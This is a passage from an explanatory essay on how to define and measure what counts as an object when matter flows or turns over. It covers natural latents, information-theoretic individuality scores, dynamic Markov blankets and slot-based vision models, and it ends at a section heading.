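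The second theorem is about whether two observers, Alice and Bob, can translate each other's concepts. Suppose they make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses, only if hers is a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ itself, since anyone who knows X₁ has nothing more to learn about it from X₂, or he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be something that can be worked out from either part alone.

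This is the mathematical core of the claim that different minds will arrive at the same abstractions. But it assumes that Alice and Bob already divide the world into the same two parts. That assumption may be reasonable for a person and an AI system that share a sense of which places and times are close together, but how to divide up stuff is often what is in dispute.

### Teacups, gases and poured water

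Solid bodies fit the definition well. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, an essay on what words refer to, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a simulation that records the position and orientation of every particle in a teacup. They replace this record with two summaries, a trajectory and a geometry. The trajectory is the path and changing orientation of one reference particle, and the geometry is the position of every other particle relative to it.

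If the cup has 1,000 particles and the simulation covers 100 moments, the full record takes 600,000 numbers, six for each particle at each moment. The trajectory takes 600 numbers and the geometry takes 5,994, which together is about one percent of the full record.

A cup can be summarized by its geometry and its trajectory, but neither summary would work for stirred water. The cup's geometry is a natural latent over time, because it can be determined from any one moment and, if the cup moves about randomly for long enough, nothing else about its early state helps predict its late state. The cup's trajectory is a natural latent over particles, because anyone who knows the geometry can work out the whole cup's path from the path of any one particle.

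Wentworth and Lorell say they prove nothing about the teacup. They also point out that if there are two cups on the table, the definition gives a single "geometry" that describes both. It therefore can't yet individuate even the easiest objects.

A gas has a natural latent, even though it has neither a geometry nor a trajectory. Suppose the gas is in a closed box at equilibrium. A thermometer gives almost the same reading in any small region, which satisfies redundancy. Given the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one region don't help predict those in a distant region, which satisfies mediation. The average energy of the molecules, which determines the temperature of a simple gas, is also a natural latent between the gas now and the gas later.

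The other details don't survive the molecules' collisions. In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth illustrates how little missing information it takes to ruin a prediction, using a randomly chosen function that turns a million bits into one bit. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits can do no better than guess the output, because the 50 unknown bits allow about a million billion possible inputs, almost exactly half of which give a 1.

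Temperature doesn't make any part of the gas an object, though. Wentworth uses "this cubic meter of air" as an example of something people can point to but can't follow. Five minutes later, the phrase could mean the same region of space, the same molecules now scattered around the room, or a region that has drifted with the breeze. Even "the same region of space" could be fixed relative to the ground or to a passing train. Wentworth thinks there is no natural answer. The boundary proposal helps explain why, because the air keeps so little of its internal arrangement that none of the three boundaries saves much information compared with the others.

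The quantity we choose can also affect whether we see one body of gas or two. If two sealed cylinders of gas push against each other through a movable piston, they reach the same pressure but can stay at different temperatures. Pressure is then a natural latent across both cylinders, while each cylinder has its own temperature.

The definition gives a clearer answer about the cup of water poured into two glasses. The total volume stays the same, and we can find it by measuring the cup beforehand or both glasses afterwards, so it is a good candidate for a natural latent between the earlier water and the later water. It is not a natural latent between the two glasses, because measuring one glass does not give the total, and someone who knows the total can work out what is in one glass from what is in the other. Both conditions for a natural latent therefore fail. This lets us say that it is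 the same water over time without calling the water in the two glasses one object.

A comment on Wentworth's post gives an abstract version of this problem. Suppose the laws of physics act on a long string of random bits and always flip an even number of them at a time. Whether the number of ones is odd or even then never changes, but working it out requires looking at every bit. So a quantity can last forever and still not be a natural latent among the parts of a system.

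What survives also depends on how much time passes. *Natural Latents* describes systems that, over some period, keep one part of their state and thoroughly scramble the rest. The part they keep should be a natural latent between the period's beginning and end. Silicone putty keeps its shape during a bounce but only its volume over an hour on a table, so its shape should be a natural latent over the bounce but not over the hour.

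### A flock of 1,000 birds

A calculation for an invented flock of 1,000 birds shows how the definition applies to an aggregate. The birds have a shared velocity, and each bird's eastward speed differs from the shared eastward speed by independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second.

One bird's velocity typically differs from the shared velocity by about 1 metre per second. Averaging 500 birds reduces the typical error to 1/√500, or about 0.045 metres per second, because independent errors partly cancel. The shared velocity is therefore redundant, since it can be estimated almost equally well from either half of the flock. It also mediates between the halves, because once it is known, the birds differ only by independent noise and one half provides no more information about the other.

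Which birds make up the flock hardly matters. If 100 birds leave and 100 others join and match the shared velocity, the average velocity of either half is just as accurate as before. The same would be true if new birds gradually replaced all the old ones. The flock's heading passes the test despite complete turnover and the air between the birds.

To express the errors in bits, we have to round the velocity, because we can't measure it to endless decimal places from any number of birds. We assume the shared eastward velocity could be anything from −10 to 10 metres per second, where negative values mean westward motion. The table shows how the errors depend on the rounding.

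| Rounded to the nearest | Bits in the summary | Bits uncertain after seeing one half | Bits the halves still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 4.3 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 m/s | 5.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 m/s | 6.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Coarser rounding makes the summary's last digit easier to determine from either half, but it discards more of the digits that both halves agree on. With rounding to 0.2 metres per second, the uncertainty about the last digit and the information lost are each roughly half a bit, out of nearly seven, so the heading passes only approximately.

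Real flocks fit this definition less well. The starlings over Rome deviated from their average velocity in large groups that spanned the flock, so an observer who knew the shared heading could still learn something about one half of the flock from the other. Wentworth and Lorell usually deal with such local links by choosing parts that are far apart. But if the links lengthen as the flock grows, as the Rome measurements suggest, no two parts of the flock are far enough apart.

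Even in the invented flock, the heading doesn't show where the flock ends. If a second flock always happened to fly on the same heading, that heading would be a natural latent over both flocks. To separate them, we would need other information, such as the distance between them or a boundary like the one around the flower. Similarly, the shared velocity of cars in a steady stream of traffic would be a natural latent over all the cars.

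### Eddies

In *Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) expect that recognizable "objects" in a flow, such as eddies, can be described by their geometry and trajectory, as a teacup can, "modulo adjustments for nonrigid objects". They also expect every kind of structure that is natural in fluids to match some kind of concept that people can already put into words, and they would regard a clear exception as disproving their version of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

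An eddy is a localized rotation in a flow. Its trajectory would be the path of its centre, and its geometry might be its width and how fast it spins at each distance from the centre. Water can enter and leave without changing either, so turnover is no more a problem than it was for the flower.

The adjustments could be substantial, however. A teacup keeps its geometry until somebody breaks it, whereas eddies stretch, merge and fade. A 1922 rhyme by the meteorologist Lewis Richardson, recounted by Johnson, describes turbulence as big whirls feeding smaller ones until viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, stops them. If an eddy's width changes while it crosses a pond, its early width can be a natural latent only over a period too short for the width to change much. Wentworth and Lorell don't say how to define a changing geometry or how long a geometry has to last.

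Commenting on the essay, "tailcalled" raised a different problem. A learner that relies on information will introduce a new concept when it has plenty of evidence for it. Boulders provide plenty because they are common, large and long-lasting, and you can infer a lot about a boulder from any part of it. In a fluid, the same learner would soon pick up on temperature, pressure, pollution and the direction of flow. It would be very slow to form a concept of eddies, which are rarer, more varied and short-lived. The commenter suspected that people notice eddies because of their magnitude rather than the amount of evidence for them.

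Wentworth replied that a natural latent doesn't need so much repetition. If a random quarter of a video of an eddy is covered, a viewer can still make a decent guess at what is underneath. If a quarter of the frames are missing in one block, a viewer can also guess roughly what happened in between. Wentworth thinks the definition requires only about this much redundancy and persistence.

This is a good answer to whether a single eddy has a summary that its parts share, but a weaker one to how a learner would come to use that summary. The learner would still need to encounter enough eddies, or watch one for long enough, to find the summary worth having. Passing the test with the covered video is also not enough to make something an object, since most people could fill in a missing quarter of a striped wallpaper.

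The commenter accepted that the reply might satisfy the definition of a natural latent, but asked how someone who sees the video and hears the word "eddy" would know that it refers to the swirl and not to the water, the centre of the swirl or the video itself. Natural latents can narrow the candidates, but they don't rank them. An eddy lacks the cohesion and sharp edge that make one candidate stand out in the case of a teacup.

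### Proofs, arguments and missing tests

The two theorems about natural latents are mathematical, so they hold for flowing matter whenever their assumptions do. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a second, shorter proof of the theorem that a mediator determines whatever the parts redundantly reveal. A related result, which Wentworth calls the Telephone Theorem, is that information can travel a long way only if something approximately conserves it. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of the research programme, includes a formal proof of that theorem.

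The redundancy condition above is strict, because one part has to determine the latent almost completely, with nearly zero entropy left over. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses "determined" in this sense. A weaker condition is that after someone has seen one part, seeing the other adds little information about the latent. In the invented flock, the exact shared velocity meets the weaker condition with an error of half a bit, but it can never meet the strict one because its decimals never end. The rounded velocity meets the strict condition almost as well as the exact velocity meets the weaker one. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that, in general, wherever a latent meets the weaker condition, another meets the strict one with a comparable error. This result took longer to establish than the earlier one.

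In April 2025 they offered $500 for a solution, and that August they published a proof, but one step was invalid and they could not repair it. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen also worked on the problem, and a new proof followed about a year after the first. The new proof makes the theory more robust, because people who think in probabilities and people who think in definite categories can rely on nearly the same summaries, but it doesn't make the theory better at finding boundaries.

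The boundary proposal and the claims about chairs, teacups and gases are all arguments, although the one about gases relies on well-established physics. Wentworth describes the boundary proposal as something that could be formalized but hasn't been, and neither the flower nor the wave has been simulated. The claim about eddies is a prediction that somebody could check with an ordinary fluid simulation, by measuring how many bits of information one part of an eddy gives about another once the eddy's position, width and spin are known.

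The closest thing to an experiment is a small check in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. Lorell ran a standard clustering program twice, from different starting points, on four measurements each of about 150 irises. The theory implied that the cluster labels from one run should leave at most 0.37 bits of uncertainty about the labels from the other, or 0.44 bits in the opposite direction. The actual figure was 0.22 bits in both directions, out of about 1.57 bits. The theorem requires both runs to make the same predictions about new flowers, but they did not quite do so, and Wentworth and Lorell don't yet know how to allow for the difference. The check only sorted flowers into kinds and involved nothing that moved, so it doesn't test whether the definition covers matter that flows.

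One reader of *The Plan* complained that the theory lumps together particular objects, such as one tree, with general concepts, such as "tree". Fluids make the complaint more pressing, since temperature, heading and the spin of an eddy can all be natural latents, but only the spin seems to belong to an object. *The Plan* also lists finding the laws that connect high-level variables as an unsolved problem. So even if position, width and spin are the right variables for an eddy, the theory doesn't yet provide a way to work out how eddies move or what happens when two meet.

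Redundancy is easier to find in uniform stuff than in complicated things. Every region of a gas at equilibrium reveals the temperature of the whole, but a single atom from a dog could equally have come from a cat or an elephant, and one arm of an intricate machine may not reveal what the machine is doing. Wentworth agrees that requiring every part to reveal the whole is too strict for most everyday concepts. One alternative is to require only that most random samples of, say, 2 percent of the atoms reveal it. The simplest version of this fails because information can be spread across many parts so that any sufficiently large sample reveals it but no single part reveals anything. Wentworth and Lorell are still looking for a condition that works for the dog as well as the gas.

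## Can being an object be measured by degrees?

Under Wentworth's definitions, candidates mostly either qualify as objects, within some margin of error, or don't. Other researchers have proposed scores that could rate a stone, a flame and a flock on one scale. Most of this work comes from biology and neuroscience, where the aim is to find organisms in measurements without first deciding what an organism looks like.

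### How well a thing's past predicts its future

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) imagine visitors trying to identify living individuals on a distant planet. The visitors can't look for cell walls or familiar ways of reproducing, because the local life may have neither. Krakauer and colleagues therefore define an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future, and let individuality vary continuously.

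To calculate it, a researcher divides everything measured into a system and its environment. S is the system's state now, S′ is its state one step later, and E is the environment's state now. I(S′; S) is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about S′. A vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The three scores are

Organismal individuality: A∗ = I(S′; S)

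Colonial individuality: A = I(S′; S | E)

Environmental determination: nC = I(S′; E | S)

The organismal score, A∗, is high when the system's present state is enough to predict its next one. It includes information about the environment that the system already carries, as an organism does through inheritance or learning. The colonial score leaves out any predictive information that the environment also provides, but it includes information available only from the system and environment together. Krakauer and colleagues think it suits microbes, which depend on constant exchange with their surroundings. The last score, nC, measures how much the environment adds to the prediction once the system's state is known. A∗ and nC add up to all the information that the present states of the system and environment provide about the system's next state.

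In a small example like the paper's, the system and its environment are each either on or off. At each step the system follows a rule 90 percent of the time and otherwise does the opposite. If the rule is to stay in the same state, someone who doesn't know the present state has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one. Someone who knows the present state can predict the next one with 90 percent accuracy, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, of uncertainty. The organismal score is the difference, 0.53 bits.

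The table adds three other rules. The environment changes at random in the first three rows, and in the last row it keeps its state 90 percent of the time.

| The system's rule | Organismal (A∗) | Colonial (A) | Environmental (nC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as it is | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Copy the environment | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Be on if system and environment match, off if they differ | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
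| Copy a slowly changing environment | 0.20 | 0 | 0.33 |

The first system keeps its state, as a stone keeps its shape. The environment alone determines what the second system does next. Under the matching rule, knowing the state of just the system or just the environment doesn't help predict what the system does next, but knowing both does.

A system that copies a slowly changing environment gets a positive organismal score, even though it keeps no information of its own. The shadow of a drifting cloud is an example. Its current position predicts its position a second later well, but only because the cloud will still be nearby. The shadow's colonial score is zero, which is the better result if a shadow isn't an object.

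All these scores vary smoothly. If the first system stays as it is 75 percent of the time instead of 90, its organismal score drops to 0.19 bits, and at 50 percent it reaches zero. As with the brain scans, a graded measurement doesn't by itself show that objecthood comes in degrees. Real things would also have to be spread along the scale instead of bunching at its ends.

In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) calculated the organismal score for simulated ecosystems. In their model, species help or hinder one another in randomly chosen ways, and offspring sometimes mutate into a different species. The team ran 10,000 simulations for each mutation rate and compared single species with groups, adjusting the scores for group size. When mutations were rare, groups of three to nine species scored higher than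 single species did. At mutation rates of 0.042 and 0.045, single species scored highest, and above about 0.05 no stable populations formed. Raising the mutation rate alone therefore changed the best candidate for "one thing" from a group to a single species, and then left no candidate. The graded view would predict this result, although the model simulates species rather than physical matter.

### Boundaries, time steps and variables

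Adding variables to the system never lowers its organismal or colonial score, so the largest possible system always does best. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can't locate a boundary without some penalty for size. Dividing by the number of variables helps, but it doesn't show how many things there are, because two unconnected copies of the first system in the table score 1.06 bits together, which is still 0.53 each. The search is also large. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is more than a million for 20 variables.

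The time step matters just as much. If a researcher observes the first system only every tenth step, they can predict the next observation from the current one with just 55 percent accuracy, and the organismal score falls from 0.53 bits to less than 0.01. Krakauer and colleagues expect regularities to disappear over very short or very long times. They hope that the search for individuals will itself reveal the right time scale and variables, but they leave the method for future work.

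A stone that never moves scores zero, because mutual information can't exceed the initial uncertainty, and there is no uncertainty about where the stone is. To give it a high score, a researcher has to consider many places where it might have been. The score therefore depends on a range of possible situations as well as on the stone.

A high nC for a whirlpool, which indicates strong determination by the environment, could mean either that the researcher has chosen the wrong unit or that the whirlpool is a special kind of individual. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues took the first view in an earlier version of the theory, in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014). By 2020 they treated environmental determination as a third form of individuality, and gave vortices in a fluid as an example.

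According to Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, the score also can't represent turnover, splitting or merging, because it compares a fixed set of variables from one step to the next. Doubrovinski calls this reading provisional and proposes following the effects of interventions instead. Under this proposal, two regions belong to the same line of descent if the contents change only a little at each step and a disturbance in the earlier region carries forward into the later one.

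Doubrovinski applies this to the ship of Theseus, whose owner replaces the planks one by one and later builds a second ship from the old ones. Changes to the original ship carry forward into both later ships, but subsequent changes to one of them don't affect the other. One individual has therefore split into two, and there is no further fact about which is the original.

The same reasoning applies to a cup of water poured into two glasses. Dye added before pouring colours the water in both glasses, while dye added to one glass afterwards colours only the water in that glass. So one body of water becomes two, and pouring them back together makes them one again.

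Doubrovinski's method is also graded, because it needs a threshold for how much change it allows at each step. A split is stronger if it holds across a wide range of thresholds, much as two clouds are more clearly separate if many optical-depth thresholds divide them. But some worlds may have no natural individuals. Doubrovinski proved that in one simple grid world, where every pattern gets copied, no region stands out from any other of the same shape.

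### A flock compared with its birds

Another score measures how much a whole reveals that its parts don't. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, take a feature V of the whole, such as the centre of a flock, and calculate

Ψ = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + … + I(Xₙ; V′)].

The first term measures how well the flock's centre predicts its future position. The other terms measure how well each bird, taken alone, predicts that position. A positive result means the whole carries information beyond what its separate parts carry.

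The team tested this on ten simulated birds that head for the centre of the flock, align with their neighbours and avoid collisions. With no avoidance the birds circled rigidly, and with strong avoidance they scattered. Ψ was positive only with intermediate avoidance, when the birds looked most like a real flock.

However, *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) showed that Ψ counts shared information more than once. Suppose the future position of the flock's centre holds one bit of uncertainty, and the present centre and each of ten birds reveal that same bit. Then Ψ is 1 − 10, or −9, although the birds have only one bit between them. Adding back the nine duplicates brings the score to zero. With the full correction, the rigid flock ranks above the intermediate one, even though the simulation settings were the same as the earlier team's.

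Neither version is a good measure of objecthood. Almost every chip of a stone shows where the whole stone is going, so a stone would score well below zero before the correction and about zero after it. Natural latents require this redundancy, which Ψ subtracts. Rosas and colleagues also stress that the result depends on how a researcher divides the system into parts.

### Blankets that stay put and blankets that move

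A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off an inside from an outside. If z is the inside, s is the outside and b is the blanket, then

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) × p(z | b).

Once someone knows the variables in a Markov blanket, knowing the inside doesn't help them predict the outside any better. The mediation condition for natural latents is similar, but a blanket's variables form a boundary between the inside and the outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced blankets as a tool for statistical models. They later became central to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, according to which anything that persists behaves as if it were predicting its surroundings.

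A blanket made of fixed pieces of matter doesn't work for a flame. If the inside is a short stretch of burning fuse and the blanket is the pieces on either side, the flame soon moves on and the blanket encloses ash. Flocks have a similar problem because the birds keep changing places, so a blanket made of particular birds would soon be scattered through the interior.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, let the Markov blanket move. This creates a new difficulty, because there are far more blankets to choose from. In a row of points that each affect only their neighbours, even a single point has a blanket, made up of the points close to it in space and time. Having a blanket is therefore no evidence that something is an object. Beck and Ramstead also require the chosen blankets to give the simplest description of the whole system.

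Their algorithm starts with measurements of many small elements, such as the positions of balls or the temperatures along a fuse. It assumes that a few hidden variables lie behind these measurements, in three groups: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the inside. The environment and the inside can affect each other only through the boundary:

next s depends on s and b

next b depends on s, b and z

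next z depends on b and z

At each moment, every element also has a label (S, B or Z) that determines which group of hidden variables explains its measurements. Labels can change, but no element can go directly from the environment to the inside. A piece of fuse might start as environment, become boundary as the flame arrives, then become part of the flame, and finally return to the environment through the boundary.

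A computer estimates the labels from the hidden variables, then the hidden variables from the labels, then the rules that govern both, and repeats the cycle. Beck and Ramstead ran this process at least ten times for each test system and kept the result with the best score. The score goes up when the model fits the data better and down when the model is more complicated.

### From Newton's cradle to a simulated cell

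The first test was a simulation of Newton's cradle, in which five balls hang in a row and a ball swinging in at one end sends another out at the far end. An older method with fixed blankets picked out one object around the middle ball, regardless of how the balls moved. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever end they were on, and the still ones as the environment. The boundary appeared only briefly, at collisions. In the second most common result, the still balls formed a boundary between a moving ball on the left and a moving ball on the right.

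Beck and Ramstead note that people tend to see the cradle in both of these ways. But in the first result, the object disappears at one end and reappears at the other without any ball crossing the middle. That violates Spelke's principle of continuity, so the "object" is closer to a movement than to a body.

The fuse is a better test of turnover. Beck and Ramstead simulated 200 flames and varied the supply of fuel and oxygen, so that some flames flickered and others died. The algorithm labelled the burning zone as the object, thin layers in front of and behind it as the boundary, and both burnt and unburnt fuse as the environment. When a flame went out, the object label disappeared. Some runs less sensibly labelled the burnt stretch as the object, for example, but these scored lower. Oddly, the hidden variables that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment, while the flame's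 own variables tracked how much heat it released.

In the third system, the Lorenz attractor, a single point circles one centre for a while and then switches unpredictably to the other. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. This is a reasonable way to divide up the motion, but nobody would say that the point stops being an object when it moves to the other centre.

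In the last test, a soup of simulated particles formed something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the early disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Some particles repeatedly changed labels as they moved between the nucleus and the membrane. The algorithm handled this turnover, but it assigned a new label when the membrane grew whip-like arms, though a person would probably see one membrane changing shape.

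The method copes well with matter that passes through a thing, at least in simulations. But none of the four systems was a liquid or a flock, and Beck and Ramstead judged the labels mainly by whether they looked sensible. They also warn that this version can't be relied on for prediction, partly because it treats all change in the hidden variables as linear.

The algorithm doesn't rank objects either. Its score is used to compare different labellings of the same data, so it can't show whether a flame is more of an object than a stone. The labels are probabilities, so a particle might be 70 percent likely to belong to the boundary, but that could just reflect uncertainty about where a sharp boundary lies.

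### Is the boundary in the world or in the model?

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object to how the free-energy literature uses Markov blankets. Baltieri (2021), a co-author of the paper, says in summary that the literature confuses "Pearl blankets" with "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is a feature of a statistical model, and researchers use it to identify variables they can ignore. A Friston blanket is supposed to be the real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. Finding a Pearl blanket doesn't establish that there is a Friston blanket, because a researcher who modelled the same system with different variables might have found a blanket somewhere else.

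The replies disagree about how damaging this is. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the distinction but see a continuum between the two readings. In *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, Kiefer and Hohwy defend a more realist view. At the other extreme, *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if one accepts Friston blankets, they cannot do what their supporters want, and *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

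The most important point for liquids is that the free-energy principle doesn't specify which variables to use (Spector and Graham, 2022). A researcher could describe stirred water by the velocity at each place, the path of each drop or the concentration of a dye, and each choice could put the Markov blanket in a different place.

Beck and Ramstead concede much of this. They say that their labels have no special metaphysical significance and are good only if they help with prediction and compression. The labels still aren't arbitrary, because two researchers who give the algorithm the same measurements should prefer the same labels, whatever they plan to use them for.

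Purposes can still influence the choice of boundary when the data are poor. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, modified the algorithm to penalize boundaries that don't meet a designer's requirements. With weak simulated data, the requirements largely decided what kind of boundary the algorithm found. This is unsurprising when the data can't settle the question, but it suggests that two of the views about objecthood may each be right in different cases, with physical facts determining the boundary of a stone and purposes determining boundaries where the evidence for any boundary is weak.

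### A stone, a flame, a flock and stirred water

Nobody has applied any one of these measures to all four, so most of the table below is inference. It covers a few seconds of observation. The Krakauer scores are for a researcher who records the position and spin of a tumbling stone, the average position and velocity of a flock, the position and height of a flame, and the water's velocity at many points. These descriptions have different numbers of variables, so the ranking uses the fraction of uncertainty about the next state that is removed by knowing the present state.

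| | Organismal score | What the environment adds | Dynamic Markov blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Highest (inferred) | Little (inferred) | Easy to find, since few numbers describe the motion (inferred) |
| Flock | Second (inferred) | Some, from wind and predators (inferred) | Probably found through the birds' shared motion (inferred) |
| Flame | Third (inferred) | A lot, from draughts and fuel (inferred) | Found in simulated fuses (computed) |
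| Stirred water | Lowest (inferred) | A lot while someone is stirring (inferred) | Probably no stable result, except perhaps for a large eddy (inferred) |

The only ranking computed with Ψ among these cases compares different settings of a simulated flock, and the correction reversed part of it. A stone would probably score lower on Ψ than a lively flock, although the table places the stone higher.

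The order of the flock and the flame is uncertain, since a candle in still air may be easier to predict than a flock under attack by a falcon. A very short time step could also erase the differences, because all four barely change over a thousandth of a second and each would score close to its maximum. If the cups are filled to different levels and the researcher records the water's volume instead of its velocities, stirred water becomes as predictable as the stone.

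## What do slot-based models do with matter that has no fixed boundary?

Object-centric models must start from pixels, whereas the methods of Krakauer, Beck and their colleagues start from measurements chosen in advance, such as positions or temperatures. These models are neural networks that describe a scene as a small set of separate entities and store each one in a vector called a slot. Many of them divide up the image using Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. Nothing in the method refers to cohesion or edges, so how it represents water, sand or sky depends on how it divides the image among the slots.

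### How Slot Attention divides up an image

First, an ordinary image network turns the picture into N feature vectors, one for each small patch. Each vector describes what the patch looks like and where it is. The model also fills K slots with random starting values, which it draws from one shared distribution. It then compares every patch with every slot:

M_ij = k(x_i) · q(s_j) / √D

Here x_i is the vector for patch i and s_j is slot j. The learned functions k and q convert both into vectors of length D, and the score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. A softmax function turns the scores into shares:

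a_ij = exp(M_ij) / [exp(M_i1) + … + exp(M_iK)]

A slot-based model divides each patch among its slots, in shares that add up to 100 percent. If a patch scores 3, 0 and 0 with three slots, about 91 percent of it goes to the best match and 4.5 percent to each of the others. Researchers say the slots compete, because a bigger share for one leaves less for the rest.

Each slot then receives a weighted average of the patches:

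u_j = Σ_i a_ij v(x_i) / Σ_i a_ij

where v is another learned function. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's previous contents, and the cycle starts again, usually for three rounds. A slot that happens to start with slightly more of a red cube comes to resemble the cube, so it gets more of the cube in the next round.

Nobody shows the model where the objects are. During training, a decoder turns each slot into a picture of its own and a mask showing where that picture applies. The masks add up to 1 at every pixel, and the model combines the pictures into a reconstruction:

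x̂ = m_1 x̂_1 + … + m_K x̂_K

Training reduces the squared difference between the reconstruction and the original image. Each slot can hold only a limited amount of information, so the model reconstructs the image better if each slot describes something simple, such as one ball.

It is unclear how much of the grouping the model has to learn. When Locatello and colleagues removed most of the learned parts, leaving a standard clustering method, the segmentation score on simple computer-generated scenes fell from 98.8 to 75.5 percent. But *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics* (2026) reports that a version with no learned parameters comes close to full Slot Attention on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs. If competition between slots produces much of the grouping without learning, the model will group whatever looks similar, whether or not it forms an object.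 Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the method "does not know about objects per-se" and could equally group colours or regions.

### What the method assumes about a scene

Someone has to choose the number of slots. Locatello's team used seven for scenes with up to six objects, and raised the number to 11 to test the same model on scenes with up to ten. This works well for solid objects, because the model can leave spare slots empty, so a rough upper limit is enough. It's harder to choose a limit for water, because a splash can produce hundreds of drops and a moment later the same water may need only one slot.

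The model also has to assign every patch, even a patch of sky that matches no slot well. The shares depend only on the differences between scores, so the model divides a patch that scores −7, −10 and −10 exactly as it divides one that scores 3, 0 and 0. People seem able to leave some things unassigned, such as floating dust.

All slots have the same format, and any slot can hold any entity. Locatello and colleagues compare them to the object files that people seem to use to track objects. A lake therefore gets the same kind of record as a cube, with nothing to mark it as stuff rather than an object.

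Because the averaging step divides by the total share, a uniform pool produces the same average appearance whether it covers 10 patches or 100. Only the position information can reveal the difference, and it can be misleading. If half the water is in a glass on the left and half in a glass on the right, its average position is on the bare table between them. A trained network can encode position in more complex ways that avoid this, but it has to learn them.

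A uniform background is one example of stuff, and Locatello and colleagues found that their model typically spread it across all the slots. When they trained five models with 11 slots each, only one gave the background a slot of its own. This makes sense, because several slots can reconstruct a plain grey floor as well as one can, so training does little to favor either outcome. On another set of images, one training run in five cut the scene into stripes. The researchers could spot that failure by its high reconstruction error, but stripes might reconstruct a calm sea well enough to keep the error low.

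### One slot for most of a table

Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, where they trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a red cube and carry it to a target. The arm's controller got its visual input from SPOT, a slot model that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs. SPOT divides each camera image into 196 patches and sorts them into seven slots. In one example, a single slot took 122 patches, mostly table, while smaller slots held the cube, the target marker and the arm.

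Slot Attention can spread a plain surface over every slot or put most of it in one. The difference may arise because SPOT compares features from a large pretrained vision network, whereas Locatello's model learned its features from scratch on simple scenes. Either outcome is weak evidence about whether a table top or a floor is one thing.

Putting the whole table in one slot was useful for this task. Each slot holds 256 numbers, so the cube got as much room as the 122 patches of table. The arm succeeded in 55.0 percent of trials with slots, compared with 32.6 percent when the controller received one summary of each whole image and 31.7 percent with a coarse grid of patches. Li and colleagues think the slots help by stopping the controller from relying on accidental features of the whole scene. But a robot that had to wipe up spilled milk would need to distinguish the milk from the table,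 and the method doesn't guarantee that they would be in different slots. The team also used SPOT's existing number of slots, seven, rather than choosing one for this task.

*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a slot may cover several entities, part of an entity or the background.

### Scores that leave out the background

Researchers usually grade these models with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how well the model's grouping matches the correct labels on whether pairs of pixels belong together. It is corrected for chance, so random grouping scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, or 100 percent. Another measure, intersection over union, divides the area that a predicted mask and a labelled object share by the total area they cover. Its average is called mIoU. The foreground versions, FG-ARI and FG-mIoU, leave out all pixels labelled as background.

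Suppose a photograph of a pond has 10,000 pixels, and two toy boats take up 1,000 of them. If the labels treat the water as background, FG-ARI is calculated only from pairs of boat pixels, which are about one percent of all the pairs in the picture. A model that puts each boat in a separate slot gets a perfect score, whether the water has its own slot, is divided in stripes among several slots or is split between the boats' slots. This is why Locatello's model could spread the floor over all its slots and still score 98.8 percent.

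FG-ARI also favours dividing a scene into too few pieces. In *When Slots Compete*, Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) raised their FG-ARI from 32 to 64 on one set of images by merging slots, but they considered the figure potentially misleading and left it out of their comparisons. They prefer measures such as mean best overlap (mBO), which finds the predicted mask that best fits each labelled object. A boat mask that spills far into the water gets a low mBO score, but mBO still can't measure how well a model handles the water unless somebody has labelled the water as a region.

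These scores do measure something useful for solid objects. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) used slot models from different stages of training to plan how to push a T-shaped block. Planning success rose with FG-ARI (correlation 0.96), but the gains levelled off once the slots were good. They levelled off earlier in a task with small cubes, and the team warns that the scores are less informative when the important objects are small. Matter that the labels count as background is an extreme case, since FG-ARI doesn't measure how well a model represents it.

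### SlotPi and the prediction of fluids

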